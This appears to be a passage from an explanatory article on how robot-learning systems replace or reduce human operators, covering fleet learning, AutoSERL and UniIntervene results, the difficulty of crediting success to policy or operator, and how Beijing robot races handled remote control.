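*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes the person from part of the training as well as from the test. Policies trained on human demonstrations of five tasks succeeded in 36.3 per cent of attempts on average. Operators then corrected the robots, as in HG-DAgger, which raised the average to 81.0 per cent. Finally, the robots practised without further demonstrations or corrections while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the average rose to 97.3 per cent.

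In the last stage, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end of each failed attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, usually keeps the ten closest matches, and trains the policy on them more often. The policy therefore copies what some robot did when it got through a similar situation. For example, a robot that drops a phone case can learn from another that placed one properly.

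The test was stricter than most because it used two robots that had contributed no training data and allowed no human intervention. Each robot attempted every task 60 times. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent after training with 96 robots. Each figure is based on 120 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Success reached 86.7 per cent with a fleet of 16, but each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so the larger fleet also had more data.

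Six people drove the robots through the same tasks by remote control and succeeded at phone packing 75.0 per cent of the time. This complicates the earlier example, in which supervised success was 100 per cent. If an operator sometimes takes over and fails where the policy would have succeeded, removing the operator raises the success rate.

People still reset the scene after each attempt and repaired the hardware. During the 96-robot run, something went wrong with a robot every 22 minutes on average. People also decided what counted as a properly packed phone. This fleet keeps improving without the corrections, but the program needs the labels to identify which attempts to copy.

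An operator's habits can also affect how a policy performs when it is tested without the operator. When the researchers applied HG-DAgger to a single robot, the resulting policy sometimes did worse on the harder tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. They suggest that the HG-DAgger policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour.

### Putting a program in the operator's place

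Engineers can replace the operator with software. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AutoSERL, which builds its interventions from a single recorded demonstration.

The program follows a short window that slides along the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the program moves it back, unless that would return it to a part of the path it has already passed. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program treats it as stuck, moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off for the rest of training.

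Liu, Yu and colleagues disabled all interventions for the final tests, and the policies succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks. The table gives the shortest training time that led to a perfect score, with HIL-SERL's human operator for comparison.

| Task | AutoSERL (program intervenes) | HIL-SERL (person intervenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
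| Hanging up a coat hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Pulling open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

The conditions were easy because nothing in the scene varied between attempts. Still, the policy had learned more than the demonstration showed. It finished the power plug task in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

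The two parts of the operator's job depended on each other. With the program that steers the gripper back to the path but without the one that frees it, the robot learned worse than with no interventions, apparently because the steering led the arm into awkward positions and left it there. Switching off the help also mattered, since on the drawer task a policy that kept receiving it got worse after about 19,500 steps. The researchers attributed this partly to reliance on the corrections.

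Much of what the human contributed beyond the role itself came before and after the movement. A person gave the demonstration, picked the two points on the path that define a recovery, and labelled the successes that served as reward. A person can also notice when the role no longer fits the situation. AutoSERL's program compares the gripper's position with a recorded path and does not check where the socket is. One experiment varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres but kept the socket in place. If someone had moved the socket, the program would have kept guiding the arm to the old location, while an operator would have seen the problem at once.

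AutoSERL shows that, for a fixed scene and a known path, a few geometric rules can do the operator's job as well as a person. The operator could still have been part of the system that learned, just as a hip joint is part of a patient even though a surgeon can replace it with a titanium one.

UniIntervene replaces only some of the human interventions. It estimates how much progress the robot is making and steps in when the estimate has stayed flat or fallen for a while. It then finds a similar moment in a store of earlier recordings and steers the robot towards a more promising position reached later in that recording. People remain on hand for unsafe or unfamiliar cases. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate during training was 14.6 per cent with UniIntervene, compared with 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL. The success rate after training was 88 per cent with UniIntervene and 81 per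 cent with HIL-SERL, but with 20 attempts per task, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The lower rate, 14.6 per cent, counts only human steps. The other 85.4 per cent can include steps when the program was steering, so the policy didn't necessarily manage them all by itself. The 88 per cent success rate may also include the program's help. Liu, Yu and colleagues state that they switched their program off for testing. Deng and colleagues don't say whether they did, and they describe the program as overriding the policy whenever progress stalls while the system is in use. If the program was running during testing, 88 per cent is the success rate of the policy and program together, and nobody has measured the policy alone. This makes no difference to a customer who buys both together, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether it is the policy or the robot that acts.

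### When subtraction misleads

An unaided success is good evidence that the robot can now do the task under the test conditions, but it doesn't show where the goal came from. A policy corrected by an operator and one corrected by AutoSERL's program can both score 50 out of 50.

The score is also weak evidence of whether the policy would pursue the same goal in new conditions. The 96-robot study tested on robots that took no part in training, which helps, but they were the same model doing the same tasks. For example, a policy that steers by a screw next to the port will pass every test in which the screw is in its usual place.

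If a robot fails once the person is taken away, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because removing the person can remove more than their corrections. Collier and colleagues' robot arm moved only while someone pushed the joystick, even when the robot chose the direction, so without a person it would score zero however well it aimed.

We also can't divide the credit by removing each party in turn. Reddy and colleagues' simulated pilot and copilot landed successfully 28.7 per cent of the time together, while the pilot alone managed 15 per cent and the copilot alone 2.6 per cent. Removing the copilot therefore lowers the success rate by 13.7 percentage points, and removing the pilot lowers it by 26.1. These losses add up to 39.8 points, more than the pair's entire success rate, because the landings that needed both are counted twice.

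### Who is driving?

Someone watching a video of a robot usually can't run any of these tests. The operator may be in the next room or, as with the cleaning robot in San Francisco, in another country. A short text accompanying China Daily's *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* (2026) describes the robots as working with "no remote control" and "without human intervention", but gives viewers no way to check this. Even a truthful video may show only the best attempt. A robot that succeeds one time in five needs five takes on average to produce a good clip. A useful caption would state whether anyone could send the robot commands, whether they did, and how many attempts the film-makers left out.

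Race organisers have had to address the question openly because the answer affects who wins. In Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, operators had to guide most of the machines the whole way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, more than 100 teams entered, and about 40 per cent of the robots navigated by themselves. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 (CGTN, 2026).

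A remote-controlled robot from the company Honor crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the penalty raised its time to about 57 minutes 59 seconds. Another Honor robot, which steered itself, won the title with a time of 50 minutes 26 seconds. The remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat it.

The factor of 1.2 penalized the use of a driver but didn't measure what the driver did. "Remote-controlled" presumably meant that the driver steered and set the pace, since nobody could command every joint of a running robot by hand. The robot kept its own balance in both categories, so the penalty applied to one of several layers of control.

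At the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, the organisers made the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay fully autonomous. *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* (Yang, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes how they scored autonomous and human-controlled robots alike in the obstacle races. They wanted to compare how well the robots coped with rough ground, and for that comparison it hardly matters whether a person or the robot chooses the route.

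Operators still had work to do in the "fully autonomous" races. According to Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), an operator listened for the starting gun and sent the command to run, so a false start was a human error. At the finish, officials used an intercom to prompt operators to stop the robots remotely, and a padded barrier stood at the end of the 100-metre track. In between, the robots ran without a driver, using a three-dimensional map of the hall that their teams had made beforehand, so the races didn't test whether they could run in a building they hadn't mapped.
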